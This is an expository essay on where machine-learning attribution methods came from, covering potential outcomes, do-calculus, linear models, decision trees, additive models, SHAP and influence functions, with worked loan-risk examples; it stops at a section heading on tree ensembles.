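# Where attribution methods came from: causal inference, readable models, gradient saliency, LIME, SHAP and influence functions

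## What is an attribution, and how can we tell where a method came from?

An attribution is a set of scores that divides responsibility for a machine learning model's output among the things that produced it. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a risk score of 5. An attribution might assign 3 of those points to a missed payment and 2 to debt. Other attributions score the loan records the model learned from, or the model's internal parts. Researchers have published dozens of methods for computing such scores, and much of the mathematics is older than the models. Some of it comes from cooperative game theory, robust statistics, the calculus of neural networks, and work on models simple enough for a person to read. Causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, is also a source for some methods, though fewer than people tend to assume.

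### What gets a score

A model is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). The input is a list of features x₁, x₂, …, x_d, which might be table columns, words or pixels. The output is a number, such as a risk score or the probability that a photograph shows a dog. The function depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, written θ. A simple model has a handful of parameters, and a large language model has billions.

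Training sets the model's parameters, θ. The training algorithm takes n examples z₁, …, zₙ, each usually an input paired with its correct answer, and measures the model's error on each one with a loss L(z, θ), which is larger when the answer is worse. It then searches for parameters θ̂ that make the average loss small. For neural networks, this search uses gradients. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that can be varied, and each slope is the rate at which the result changes as that number changes. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. An attribution method may instead hold the parameters fixed and use a different gradient, that of the output with respect to the input features.

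Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, separate three objects that can receive scores, and their symbols are convenient:

- Feature attribution gives a score φᵢ(x) to each feature xᵢ of one input.
- Data attribution gives a score ψⱼ(x) to each training example zⱼ.
- Component attribution gives a score γₖ(x) to each internal part cₖ of the model, such as a neuron or a layer.

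All three explain the same number, f(x), and they can all be right at once. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes feature attribution as identifying the parts of the input most responsible for a prediction, and data attribution as looking for influential training examples. For the loan applicant, the debt column might account for most of the score, while a batch of badly recorded loans from years ago might account for the weight the model puts on debt. Three research communities formed around these questions, and Zhang and colleagues complain that the communities worked in isolation and coined different words for similar ideas.

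### Removal and the baseline

Most attribution methods compare what the model did with what it would have done without the thing being scored, but it is hard to define what "without" means.

The effect of a training example has a fairly clear definition. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, define it as the change in the model's parameters when the example z is deleted and the model is retrained on the remaining data. Retraining for each of a million examples would take too much computation, so much of data attribution consists of ways to avoid it. Deletion is less clearly defined when a system gathers its own data as it learns, because we must choose whether to keep the later data as it was or let the altered learner collect it again. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that most disagreements in that area come from choices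 like this, and only rarely from the quality of the estimates.

Removing a component usually means overwriting its value. In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig and colleagues study gender bias in language models. They leave a sentence unchanged but set one component to the value it would have had if the sentence had said "man" instead of "nurse".

Features are hard to remove because a model can't run without a value for each input. Someone has to choose a replacement value, called the baseline and written x′. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame, which is by comparing the outcome with one in which the suspected cause was absent. For object recognition they suggest an all-black image. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*,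 list other common choices, including the average input, a random draw from the training data and a blurred copy of the image. They conclude that no feature attribution method is free of assumptions.

The baseline x′ determines the total to be divided, f(x) − f(x′). An attribution satisfies completeness if its scores add up to exactly that total. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* that economists who study how to share the cost of a project already called this condition budget balance.

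### A worked example: who gets the shared two points?

One small function is enough to show what the methods disagree about:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2·x₁ + x₂ + 2·x₁·x₂

Let x₁ = 1 mean that a loan applicant missed a payment, and let x₂ = 1 mean that the applicant has high debt. The input to explain is (1, 1), an applicant with both. The baseline is (0, 0), an applicant with neither.

| Missed payment (x₁) | High debt (x₂) | Output f |
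|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |

There are 5 points to explain. Two of them come from x₁ whatever x₂ is, and one comes from x₂ whatever x₁ is. The remaining two come from the term 2·x₁·x₂, which is zero unless both features are present. Call s the part of those two points that goes to the missed payment. Then

φ₁ = 2 + s and φ₂ = 1 + (2 − s) = 3 − s,

and the scores add up to 5 for every value of s. So completeness does not settle the matter, and neither does staring at f. A rule for choosing s has to come from somewhere else, and the places where people went looking for one make up a good deal of the history of attribution.

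The obvious shortcuts avoid choosing s, but their attributions don't sum to the total of 5. Switching each feature on alone gives gains of 2 and 1, which sum to 3 because neither feature gets the shared points. Starting from (1, 1) and switching each feature off alone gives drops of 5 − 1 = 4 and 5 − 2 = 3, which sum to 7 because both features get the shared points in full.

Sun and Sundararajan give a business example of the same fault. A firm's spending on an imported good is the amount it buys, times the unit price abroad, times the exchange rate. When the amount goes from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. Multiplying each variable's change by the slope at the final values attributes 18 to the amount, 82.5 to the price and 30 to the exchange rate. These attributions add up to 130.5, which is 44.5 more than the actual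 rise.

The baseline matters as much as the rule. If we keep the same model and applicant but compare the applicant with somebody who has high debt and no missed payment, (0, 1), the difference becomes 5 − 1 = 4. Debt is the same in both cases, so the missed payment accounts for the whole difference and the choice of s no longer matters.

The example favors the methods in one respect, because it is a multilinear function, meaning that it is linear in each variable when the others are held fixed. One well-known rule averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, and another adds up slopes along the straight line from baseline to input. Sun and Sundararajan prove that these two rules always agree on multilinear functions, even with a separate nonlinear term added for each variable, but can disagree on any other function. Agreement on this example is therefore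 no evidence that they would agree on a neural network.

### Descent, reinvention and equivalence

A resemblance between these methods is weak evidence that one came from another, because so many of them compare an output with and without something. When two methods look alike, one may be documented as deriving from the other, they may have been invented independently, or someone may have proved them equivalent later. A history that confuses these cases will be wrong about who knew what.

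Documented descent means that the later authors state or cite where the idea came from. Koh and Liang introduce influence functions as a classic technique from robust statistics, and credit work by the statistician R. Dennis Cook from 1977 onwards and a 1972 memorandum by Louis Jaeckel of Bell Laboratories. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, by Vig and colleagues, follows definitions of direct and indirect effects that the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 2001. Inherited ideas also bring their original assumptions. The formula that Koh and Liang took over assumes a smooth, bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. Deep networks do not have such a loss, so a good part of their paper tests how well the formula works when its assumptions fail.

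Independent reinvention means that people arrived at the same idea without getting it from each other. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, which scores features with a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a game's payoff among its players. They showed that a specially weighted regression yields Shapley's values. In a footnote, they report that while preparing the manuscript they discovered that an equivalent formulation already existed in econometrics, and they cite a 1988 work by Charnes and colleagues. They also say that Datta, Sen and Zick independently proposed a sampling procedure in 2016 that was nearly identical to an earlier one by Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Readers have to take such claims partly on trust, because a paper can't prove that its authors hadn't read the earlier work.

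The best-known result in the SHAP paper is an equivalence proved after the methods it covers already existed. Lundberg and Lee show that six existing methods all produce explanations of one form, a constant plus one term per feature. Three of them already used Shapley's mathematics, but the other three did not. Those were LIME, which fits a simple model around one input, and DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores backwards through a neural network. The earlier version of the paper was titled *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2016). They describe DeepLIFT's rules as heuristic choices and its connection to Shapley values as previously unappreciated. So it would be a mistake to write that DeepLIFT came from game theory, even if the formulas match. Equivalences also hold only under certain conditions. For example,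 layer-wise relevance propagation matches DeepLIFT only if every neuron's reference value is zero.

We have to infer some links from an author's earlier work. Integrated gradients, for example, seems to descend from a cost-sharing rule that goes back to Robert Aumann and Shapley in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues remark that their method corresponds to this rule, though they could have noticed that after developing it. The stronger evidence is that Mukund Sundararajan co-wrote the 2011 paper on multilinear functions, which had already applied the Aumann-Shapley rule to attribution.

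In 1923 the statistician Jerzy Neyman described the effect of a treatment by comparing what the same plot of land would yield under different treatments. Donald Rubin and Pearl developed the theory of causal effects from the 1970s on. SHAP makes a similar comparison, between a model's output with and without a feature, so it is easy to imagine a lineage almost a century long that runs from Neyman through Rubin and Pearl to SHAP.

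The citations do not support it. Lundberg and Lee list ten references: Shapley, Young and Charnes on the theory of games, and seven papers on explaining predictions or regressions. Neyman, Rubin and Pearl are all missing, and so is Paul Holland, whose 1986 article did much to spread Rubin's framework. None of the four is among the 29 references in the LIME paper either, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Koh and Liang even call their question a "counterfactual", the standard causal term for what would have happened otherwise, and still cite none of them. (A hasty search of their list does turn up Pearlmutter, who found a fast way to multiply by a matrix of second derivatives.)

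Ideas can influence a paper that doesn't cite their source. Lundberg and Lee cite Datta, Sen and Zick, so causal thinking could have reached them indirectly, and researchers also learn from colleagues without citing anyone. But anyone who claims that one line of work influenced another still needs some evidence.

A method's origin matters because a reader who thinks SHAP descends from potential outcomes will expect its scores to be causal effects. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that the scores are causal only under assumptions that people seldom state and that hold even less often.

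### Timeline

The dates for decision trees and additive models follow Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*.

- 1923: Neyman set out the yields that a plot of land would give under each treatment.
- 1953: Shapley published his rule for dividing a game's payoff.
- 1972: Jaeckel described the infinitesimal jackknife, a forerunner of influence diagnostics.
- 1974: Rubin extended potential outcomes to studies without random assignment.
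- 1974: Frank Hampel published the influence curve in robust statistics.
- 1974: Aumann and Shapley extended Shapley's value to games with a continuum of players.
- 1977: Cook measured how far one observation moves a fitted regression.
- 1984: Leo Breiman and colleagues published CART, a method for learning decision trees.
- 1986: Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models.
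- 1986: Holland named the fundamental problem of causal inference.
- 1995: Pearl published the do-calculus, a set of rules for reasoning about interventions.
- 1996: Craven and Shavlik extracted readable decision trees from trained neural networks.
- 2001: Breiman defended accurate black-box models against statisticians' preference for simple ones.
- 2010: Baehrens and colleagues explained individual classifications with gradients.
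- 2010: Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained them with game theory.
- 2013: Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman made gradient saliency maps for image classifiers.
- 2016: Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME.
- 2017: Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP.
- 2017: Sundararajan and colleagues introduced integrated gradients.
- 2017: Koh and Liang brought influence functions to deep networks.
- 2019: Ghorbani and Zou applied Shapley values to training data.
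- 2019: Dominik Janzing and colleagues argued that feature attribution is a causal problem.
- 2020: Vig and colleagues applied causal mediation analysis to the insides of language models.
- 2022: Ilyas and colleagues introduced datamodels, which predict a model's output from its training subset.
- 2023: Grosse and colleagues scaled influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.
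- 2025: Zhang and colleagues argued for treating feature, data and component attribution together.
- 2026: Sarpong and Commey proposed a ten-item checklist for reporting feature attributions.

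## What did potential outcomes and do-calculus establish about causes?

Causal inference is the part of statistics that estimates what would change if somebody acted differently. Ordinary prediction can't do this, because two things may go together without either affecting the other. Two mathematical languages for causes developed during the twentieth century. In one, statisticians working on field trials wrote down the result that each plot of land would give under each treatment. In the other, a geneticist, and later economists and computer scientists, drew arrows between variables and wrote an equation for each one. The two languages can define the same effects, and we can use them to ask whether an attribution score is a causal effect and, if so, on what.

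### Potential outcomes, from Neyman to Holland

In 1923 Splawa-Neyman (later Neyman), in *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*, gave every plot in a field trial a potential yield for each variety of crop. Each plot grows only one variety, so the trial reveals only one of its potential yields. His formula for the uncertainty in the difference between two varieties' average yields contains r, the correlation between the two potential yields of the same plot. Nobody can estimate r directly, because no plot ever shows both yields. He advised setting r to 1 and accepting that this might overstate the uncertainty.

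Potential outcomes were mostly confined to the theory of randomized experiments until Rubin (1974) used them to define causal effects in nonrandomized studies too, in *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*. In his example, the effect of taking two aspirins for a headache an hour ago, instead of a glass of water, is the difference between how the head feels now and how it would have felt with the water.

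Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, gave the theory its best-known statement. (The Polish paper had no English translation until 1990, and Holland names a 1935 paper by Neyman as the earliest explicit use of the idea he had found.) He takes a population of units, such as people or plots, and writes u for any one of them. Each unit could receive a treatment t or a control c. Y_t(u) is the response that u would show under t, and Y_c(u) is the response that the same u would show under c. The causal effect of t on u, relative to c, is

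Y_t(u) − Y_c(u).

The words "relative to c" matter because, as Holland insists, it takes two causes to define an effect. He criticizes David Hume's analysis of causation for leaving this out completely. A drug may add two years of life compared with a placebo and nothing compared with a rival drug, and neither figure is the drug's "real" effect. The baseline in an attribution serves the same purpose as Holland's control. A researcher who reports that a missed payment added 4 points to a risk score, without naming the baseline, has left out the comparison that defines the effect.

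### The outcome nobody sees

Holland's "fundamental problem of causal inference" is that nobody can observe both Y_t(u) and Y_c(u) for the same unit, so nobody can observe the effect. He gives the example of a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic program. We can see her test score at the end, but not the score she would have had after a year on the standard program, because she has only one fourth-grade year.

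Holland describes two ways around the problem, and both depend on assumptions that no data can fully check. In one version of what he calls the scientific solution, we assume that things stay the same. Someone who flicks a switch and sees the room light up concludes that the switch did it, assuming that the room would otherwise have stayed dark. Holland splits this assumption into two parts. Temporal stability means that the response to the control does not depend on when we measure it. If the light had been flickering all evening, we would have less reason to trust the conclusion. Causal transience means that trying the control first does not change how the unit later responds to the treatment. Another version of the scientific solution assumes that two units are alike, so that one can stand in for the other, which is why laboratory scientists prepare their samples so carefully.

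A trained model satisfies Holland's two assumptions, as the light switch does, if we freeze its parameters and fix any random choices it makes. The same input then always gives the same output, and one run doesn't affect the next. In the loan example from the previous section, we can run the model on the applicant with a missed payment and high debt and get 5, then run it on the same applicant without the missed payment and get 1. The effect on the score is 4, which we don't need to estimate because we have observed both outcomes. For the applicant herself, as for the fourth grader, we can observe only one outcome. She did miss the payment, and rerunning the model can't show whether she would have repaid the loan if she hadn't missed it.

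The statistical solution gives up on the single unit and asks about the average causal effect, which Holland writes as

T = E(Y_t − Y_c) = E(Y_t) − E(Y_c),

where E means the average over the whole population. The second form looks like a trivial rearrangement, but it makes the problem tractable. Some units can tell us about E(Y_t) and different units can tell us about E(Y_c), so no unit has to show both.

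The units that receive t may differ from the rest, so their average response, E(Y_t | S = t), where S records which treatment a unit received, need not equal E(Y_t). Random assignment makes the two equal, because a coin toss has nothing to do with how a unit would respond. Without it, the difference between the two groups' averages is only what Holland calls the prima facie causal effect, a measure of association that may not equal T.

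An average can also hide what happens to individuals. If a fertilizer adds ten bushels on half the plots and removes ten on the other half, the average effect T is zero. Neyman and the statistician Ronald Fisher clashed over such cases in 1935. Neyman wanted to test whether the average effect was zero and thought the effect on single plots "uninteresting and academic", while Fisher wanted to test the hypothesis that the treatment made no difference on any plot. Somebody who wants an explanation of one loan decision needs to know about that particular case, and Holland warns that T may be irrelevant to a particular unit however carefully we estimate it.

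### A worked example: missed payments and lost jobs

Imagine 1,000 borrowers. Half of them have lost their jobs (Z = 1) and half have not (Z = 0). Of those who lost their jobs, 80% missed a payment (X = 1), and of the others, 20% did. Y is 1 if the borrower eventually defaults and 0 otherwise, and the share who default follows the formula

E[Y | X, Z] = 0.1 + 0.2·X + 0.5·Z.

Assume that job loss is the only thing that influences both missed payments and default.

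| Job lost (Z) | Payment missed (X) | Borrowers | Share who default | Defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 400 | 0.8 | 320 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.6 | 60 |
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 0.1 | 40 |

Of the 500 borrowers who missed a payment, 350 default, a rate of 0.7. Of the 500 who didn't, 100 default, a rate of 0.2. The raw difference is 0.5, but within each job group, a missed payment raises the default rate by only 0.2. The raw difference is too large because most of the borrowers who missed a payment had also lost their jobs. Statisticians call this confounding, and Z is the confounder.

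Holland's notation shows where the extra 0.3 comes from. If nobody had missed a payment, the people who in fact missed one would still have defaulted at a rate of 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, and the others at 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The groups would therefore have differed by 0.3 even without any missed payments, and adding the 0.2 effect of a missed payment gives the raw difference of 0.5.

A bank that trained a model on missed payments alone would get f(x) = 0.2 + 0.5x. Removing the missed payment, by changing x from 1 to 0, lowers the predicted risk by exactly 0.5, which is a true causal effect on the model's output. But if a charity paid the borrower's bill on time, her actual risk of default would fall by only 0.2 on average. Someone who used the model's 0.5 to decide whether to pay the bill would overestimate the benefit by a factor of two and a half.

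### Arrows and interventions, from Wright to Pearl

In that example we knew which variable to adjust for because the story told us. The second line of work gives a way to write such stories down and reason from them. Pearl (2010), in *The Mathematics of Causal Relations*, traces it to the geneticist Sewall Wright, who in 1921 combined equations with diagrams. If x is the severity of a disease and y the severity of a symptom, Wright would write

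y = βx + u,

where u stands for everything else that affects the symptom. The number β is a path coefficient, the strength of the arrow from disease to symptom. Algebra alone would let us turn the equation round and calculate the disease from the symptom, as though curing a cough cured the flu. Wright's arrow rules that reading out. The missing arrows carry information too, since each one asserts that one variable has no direct influence on another.

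Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, kept the arrows and dropped the straight-line equations. Each variable is now some function, of any shape, of the variables with arrows pointing into it and a random disturbance. For the borrowers, this gives

Z = f_Z(ε_Z), X = f_X(Z, ε_X), Y = f_Y(X, Z, ε_Y).

An intervention replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. To model an intervention that prevents all missed payments, we replace the equation for X with X = 0. Pearl credits the idea of "wiping out" equations to Robert Strotz and Herman Wold, who published it in 1960. He says that a 1993 book by Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines inspired much of his paper.

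This makes precise the difference between seeing and doing. If we see that a borrower has not missed a payment, the chance that she lost her job falls from 0.5 to 0.2. If we pay her bill for her, the chance stays at 0.5, because paying a bill doesn't bring back a job. Ordinary probability notation has one symbol for both situations. Pearl introduced a new one, now written do(X = x), for setting a variable from outside. (Interventional Shapley values, a version of SHAP, take their name from this distinction.)

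The do-notation also connects the two traditions. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, notes that P(Y = y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y_x = y), the probability that the potential outcome under treatment x is y. Holland takes potential outcomes as given, whereas Pearl calculates Y_x(u), the value of Y for unit u, by solving the altered equations. Later work used the same equations to separate direct from indirect effects.

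To estimate the effect of an intervention without performing it, we need to know what to adjust for. Pearl's back-door criterion answers this from the diagram. A set of variables Z will do if it contains nothing that X affects, and if it blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X. Such paths enter X "through the back door" and carry association without carrying any effect of X. If Z passes the test, then

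P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z).

For the borrowers, the only back-door path is X ← Z → Y, and adjusting for job loss blocks it. If everyone missed a payment, the default rate would be 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.55. If no one did, it would be 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.35, a difference of 0.2. The raw comparison uses the same four default rates but weights them by the mix of job losses within each payment group, P(z | x), while the formula weights them by the mix in the whole population, P(z).

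Adjusting for more variables doesn't always help. In A → B → C or A ← B → C, adjusting for B blocks the path between A and C. But when both arrows point into B, as in A → B ← C, the path carries no association until we adjust for B or for something B affects. Suppose a lender approves everyone with a high income or a long credit history and rejects everyone else. Approved borrowers with low incomes must have long histories, so income and credit history are associated among approved borrowers even if they are unrelated in the population.

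### The three rules of do-calculus

The back-door formula covers one kind of diagram. Pearl's do-calculus is a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do. If they produce an expression that contains only ordinary probabilities, we can estimate the effect from passive observation alone.

In the rules, X, Y, Z and W are separate sets of variables in a diagram G. The statement Y ⊥ Z | X, W means that X and W together block every path between Y and Z. A bar above a set's letter means we erase the arrows into its variables, and a bar below means we erase the arrows out of them.

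- Rule 1, ignoring an observation: P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in G with X̄. Once we have set X, we may drop an observation of Z that has no remaining connection to Y.
- Rule 2, exchanging doing for seeing: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in G with X̄ and Z̲. Setting Z has the same consequences for Y as observing Z, provided that X and W block every back-door path from Z to Y.
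- Rule 3, ignoring an action: P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w) if Y ⊥ Z | X, W in G with X̄ and with the arrows into Z(W) erased as well. Z(W) means those members of Z that do not lead to any member of W once the arrows into X are gone. Under this condition, setting Z does nothing to Y.

The borrowers again show how the rules work. Ordinary probability lets us split the effect of a missed payment by job status:

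P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x)).

Rule 2 lets us replace P(y | do(x), z) with P(y | x, z) because, once we erase the arrow out of X, the only path left between X and Y is X ← Z → Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it. Rule 3 lets us replace P(z | do(x)) with P(z). If we erase the arrow into X, the only path left between X and Z runs through Y, where two arrows meet, so it carries no association. Combining these replacements gives the back-door formula.

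The rules also reach effects that back-door adjustment can't. In 1957 Fisher argued that the link between smoking and lung cancer might come from genetic differences between smokers and nonsmokers. Nobody could measure the genes he had in mind, so nobody could adjust for them. Pearl shows a way round if smoking causes cancer only by depositing tar in the lungs, and if the hidden genes do not affect tar except through smoking. Then, with x for smoking, z for tar and y for cancer,

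P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(z | x) Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′).

The first factor is the effect of smoking on tar. The inner sum is the effect of tar on cancer, adjusted for smoking. Every term on the right-hand side can be estimated from observational data, and none involves the genes.

In 1995 Pearl did not know whether the three rules could derive every effect that is possible to derive. In 2006 he and Ilya Shpitser published a necessary and sufficient condition for an effect to be derivable. These results assume that the diagram is correct, and Pearl concedes that observational studies usually can't test its assumptions. In a comment printed with Pearl's 1995 paper, the statisticians David Cox and Nanny Wermuth called the rules powerful, but added that epidemiologists are wisely cautious about claiming causal effects precisely because there may be unobserved common causes. The tar formula also fails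 if smoke causes cancer other than through tar, and we can't find that out from the algebra.

### Can race or sex be a cause?

Holland and Pearl disagree about which variables may go into these formulas. Holland holds that causes are "only those things that could, in principle, be treatments in experiments", a view he and Rubin summed up in the motto "no causation without manipulation". A student may do well on an exam because her teacher coached her, and we can picture the same student without the coaching. Holland denies that she can do well because she is a woman, except in the loose sense that women on average did better than men. He argues that sex and race are attributes, and that changing one would give us a different unit. The same unit then has no second potential outcome, so the effect, which is defined as the difference between two potential outcomes, is undefined.

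This problem arises in practice in obesity research. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that the effect of obesity on mortality is badly defined, because different ways of reaching the same body mass index may carry different risks of death. In their view, it would be better to study the effects of diet or exercise.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replies that this confuses a cause with the tools for changing it. In his framework, a variable is a cause if other variables respond to it. Hormones and height respond to sex, so sex is a cause. The expression do(obesity = x) describes an ideal change in obesity that doesn't directly alter anything else, however the change came about. Pearl compares obesity to the air pressure in a tire. Nobody doubts that the pressure affects how bumpy the ride is, even though it can't be changed without changing the volume,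 the temperature or the amount of air.

The effect of a change can be useful to know even when no one can carry out the change. Pearl (2019), in *On the Interpretation of do(x)*, gives the example of diets meant to lengthen life by lowering cholesterol. Suppose, in a linear model, that a diet changes cholesterol by a, and that each unit of cholesterol changes life expectancy by b. If the diet works only through cholesterol, its effect on life expectancy is a × b. We can't set cholesterol directly, but if we learn that b is zero, we know that no diet will help by this route, including diets not yet invented. We can also test claims about b indirectly, because the diagram behind them implies other predictions, some of which we can check by experiment.

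This reply is convincing for cholesterol and less so for race. Most people would agree on what it means to lower cholesterol while leaving its causes unchanged. "Race" might mean skin color, a name, a neighborhood or the wealth of one's grandparents, and whoever draws the diagram has to decide which of these are part of the variable and which are effects of it. Most of the disagreement is about that decision, which someone has to make before Pearl's operator can give a definite answer.

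Attribution avoids part of the dispute. A lender can run the same application through its model twice, with "female" and then "male" in the sex column, and compare the scores. The treatment is a change to the form, so Holland's objection doesn't apply. The comparison shows how the model uses that column, but not what would have happened to the applicant had she been a man, because her income and work history might have been different too.

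### Causes of effects

Holland also thinks that a theory of causation should start with the effects of causes. People more often ask about the causes of effects, which he considers worthwhile but a poor foundation for a theory, because the answer keeps changing as we learn more. For example, we might first say that bacteria cause a disease, then that the toxins they produce cause it, and later that certain chemical reactions do.

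Attribution is about the causes of effects, which Holland favored less than the effects of causes. The applicant already has her score of 5 and wants to know what is responsible for it. Switching off each feature in turn gives the effects of causes, 4 points for the missed payment and 3 for the debt. But these count the shared two points twice, and the definition of a causal effect provides no rule for dividing them.

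In papers from 2001 and 2005, Joseph Halpern and Pearl defined what it means for something to cause a particular event, which they called actual causation. Checking whether the event would have happened anyway misses some causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw, so her throw fails that test. Halpern and Pearl's definition lets us hold other facts fixed while we change the suspected cause. In a simpler version that Halpern published in 2015, X = x caused an outcome if both occurred, if we can freeze some other variables at their actual values so that changing X would undo the outcome, and if no smaller part of X would pass the same test. If we freeze the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle would not have broken without Suzy's throw,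 so her throw was a cause. This definition gives a yes or no answer, but an attribution needs an amount. In 2004, Hana Chockler and Halpern proposed a degree of responsibility equal to 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the event becomes decisive. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any single remaining vote decided the result, so each of the eleven gets 1/6. Their shares add up to 11/6, so this measure doesn't satisfy completeness either.

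## What did attribution take from models built to be readable?

Linear models, decision trees and additive models need no separate attribution method, at least when they are small, because a reader can see what each feature contributed to the output. Random forests and boosted trees often predicted better, but nobody could read them, so the statisticians who built them also invented ways to summarize what the models did.

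### Scores from a linear model

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_d x_d.

It is tempting to use the coefficient βⱼ as the attribution, but its size depends on the units of the feature. It also takes no account of whether this applicant is unusual. The contribution

φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ)

solves both problems, where x̄ⱼ is the feature's average over the training data. These scores add up to the model's output minus its average output, so they satisfy completeness, with the average applicant as the baseline.

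Suppose a lender's risk score is 1 + 2·(missed payments) + 0.1·(debt in thousands of dollars). The average applicant has missed half a payment and owes $20,000, which gives a score of 4. An applicant who has missed two payments and owes $30,000 scores 8. The missed payments account for 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3 of the 4 extra points, and the debt accounts for 0.1 × (30 − 20) = 1. If the lender recorded debt in dollars, the coefficient would shrink to 0.0001, but the debt would still account for 1 point.

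### The path through a tree

A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that ends in a prediction. In 1984 Leo Breiman, Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone published CART, a method for learning such trees from data. At each step it picks the question that most reduces the prediction error, then repeats this on each branch. The explanation of a prediction is the path that led to it. For example, a borrower's score is 5 because she missed a payment and has high debt.

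The path gives reasons but no amounts. One way to get amounts is to follow the average score along the path. Take the four kinds of loan applicant from the first section, with scores of 0, 2, 1 and 5, and suppose they are equally common. The average score is 2. Among applicants who missed a payment it is 3.5, and among those who also have high debt it is 5. So the missed payment gets 1.5 points and the debt gets 1.5. But a tree that started with debt would go from 2 to 3 to 5, which gives the debt 1 point and the missed payment 2. The two trees make the same prediction for everybody, and the credit depends only on which question comes first. (SHAP later dealt with this by averaging over orders.)

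CART also came with a score for each feature over the whole tree. Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, writes it as

Iⱼ² = Σ_t i_t² · 1(v_t = j),

where t runs over the questions in the tree, v_t is the feature that question t is about, and i_t² is the improvement in squared error from asking it. In other words, we add up the improvements from every question about feature j. Friedman admits that the motivation is "based purely on heuristic arguments". In a single tree, a feature can also score low because a closely associated feature took its place in the questions, and CART had an extra procedure for uncovering such cases.

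### Additive models and backfitting

A straight line is a poor description of many relationships. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, kept the sum and let each term be a curve:

g(E[Y]) = s₀ + s₁(x₁) + … + s_d(x_d).

Here g is a fixed transformation of the expected outcome. For a probability p, it is usually the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Each sⱼ is a smooth curve learned from the data and shifted so its average is zero. The attribution to feature j is the height of its curve at this applicant's value, sⱼ(xⱼ). If the curve is a straight line, the attribution is again βⱼ(xⱼ − x̄ⱼ).

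Additive models were meant partly to be readable and partly to cope with many features. We can estimate an outcome without assuming a formula by averaging over similar cases, but with many features, hardly any cases are similar in all of them. An additive model needs only cases that are similar in one feature at a time. In data on 157 heart transplant patients, Hastie and Tibshirani's curve showed the risk of death staying about level until age 45 and then rising sharply. A conventional quadratic formula showed the risk falling and then rising, which may be misleading, though there were too few patients to decide between the two.

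The curves have to be learned together, because each one depends on what the others already account for. Hastie and Tibshirani used a procedure called backfitting, which they credit to Friedman and Werner Stuetzle in 1981. In the simplest case, where g changes nothing, it works like this:

1. Set s₀ to the average outcome and set every curve to zero.
2. Choose a feature. From each outcome, subtract s₀ and the current values of all the other curves. The remainder is called the partial residual.
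3. Smooth the partial residuals against the chosen feature, for example by averaging over nearby values. The result is that feature's new curve.
4. Move on to the next feature, and keep cycling through them until the prediction error stops falling.

The 1,000 borrowers from the previous section show why this takes several rounds. Overall, 45% default, so s₀ = 0.45. Those who missed a payment default at a rate of 0.7 and the others at 0.2, so the first curve for missed payments is +0.25 for those who missed one and −0.25 for the rest, the confounded gap of 0.5. We subtract this curve and average the remainder by job status, which gives +0.16 for borrowers who lost their jobs and −0.16 for the rest. When we refit the missed-payment curve after subtracting the job-loss curve instead, its gap shrinks to 0.31, then to 0.24 in the next round, and eventually settles at 0.2. The gap for job loss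 settles at 0.5. Both match the formula that generated the data. The predicted default rate for a borrower who lost her job and missed a payment is 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.8.

Backfitting could correct the gap only because the data had a column for job loss.

Hastie and Tibshirani warn that when features depend on each other, different sets of curves can give the same predictions. If two features were identical, we could move any part of one curve to the other without changing any prediction. They consider this less important when the purpose is prediction, but it matters a good deal for attribution because each feature's score is read from its curve.

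### A thousand trees at once

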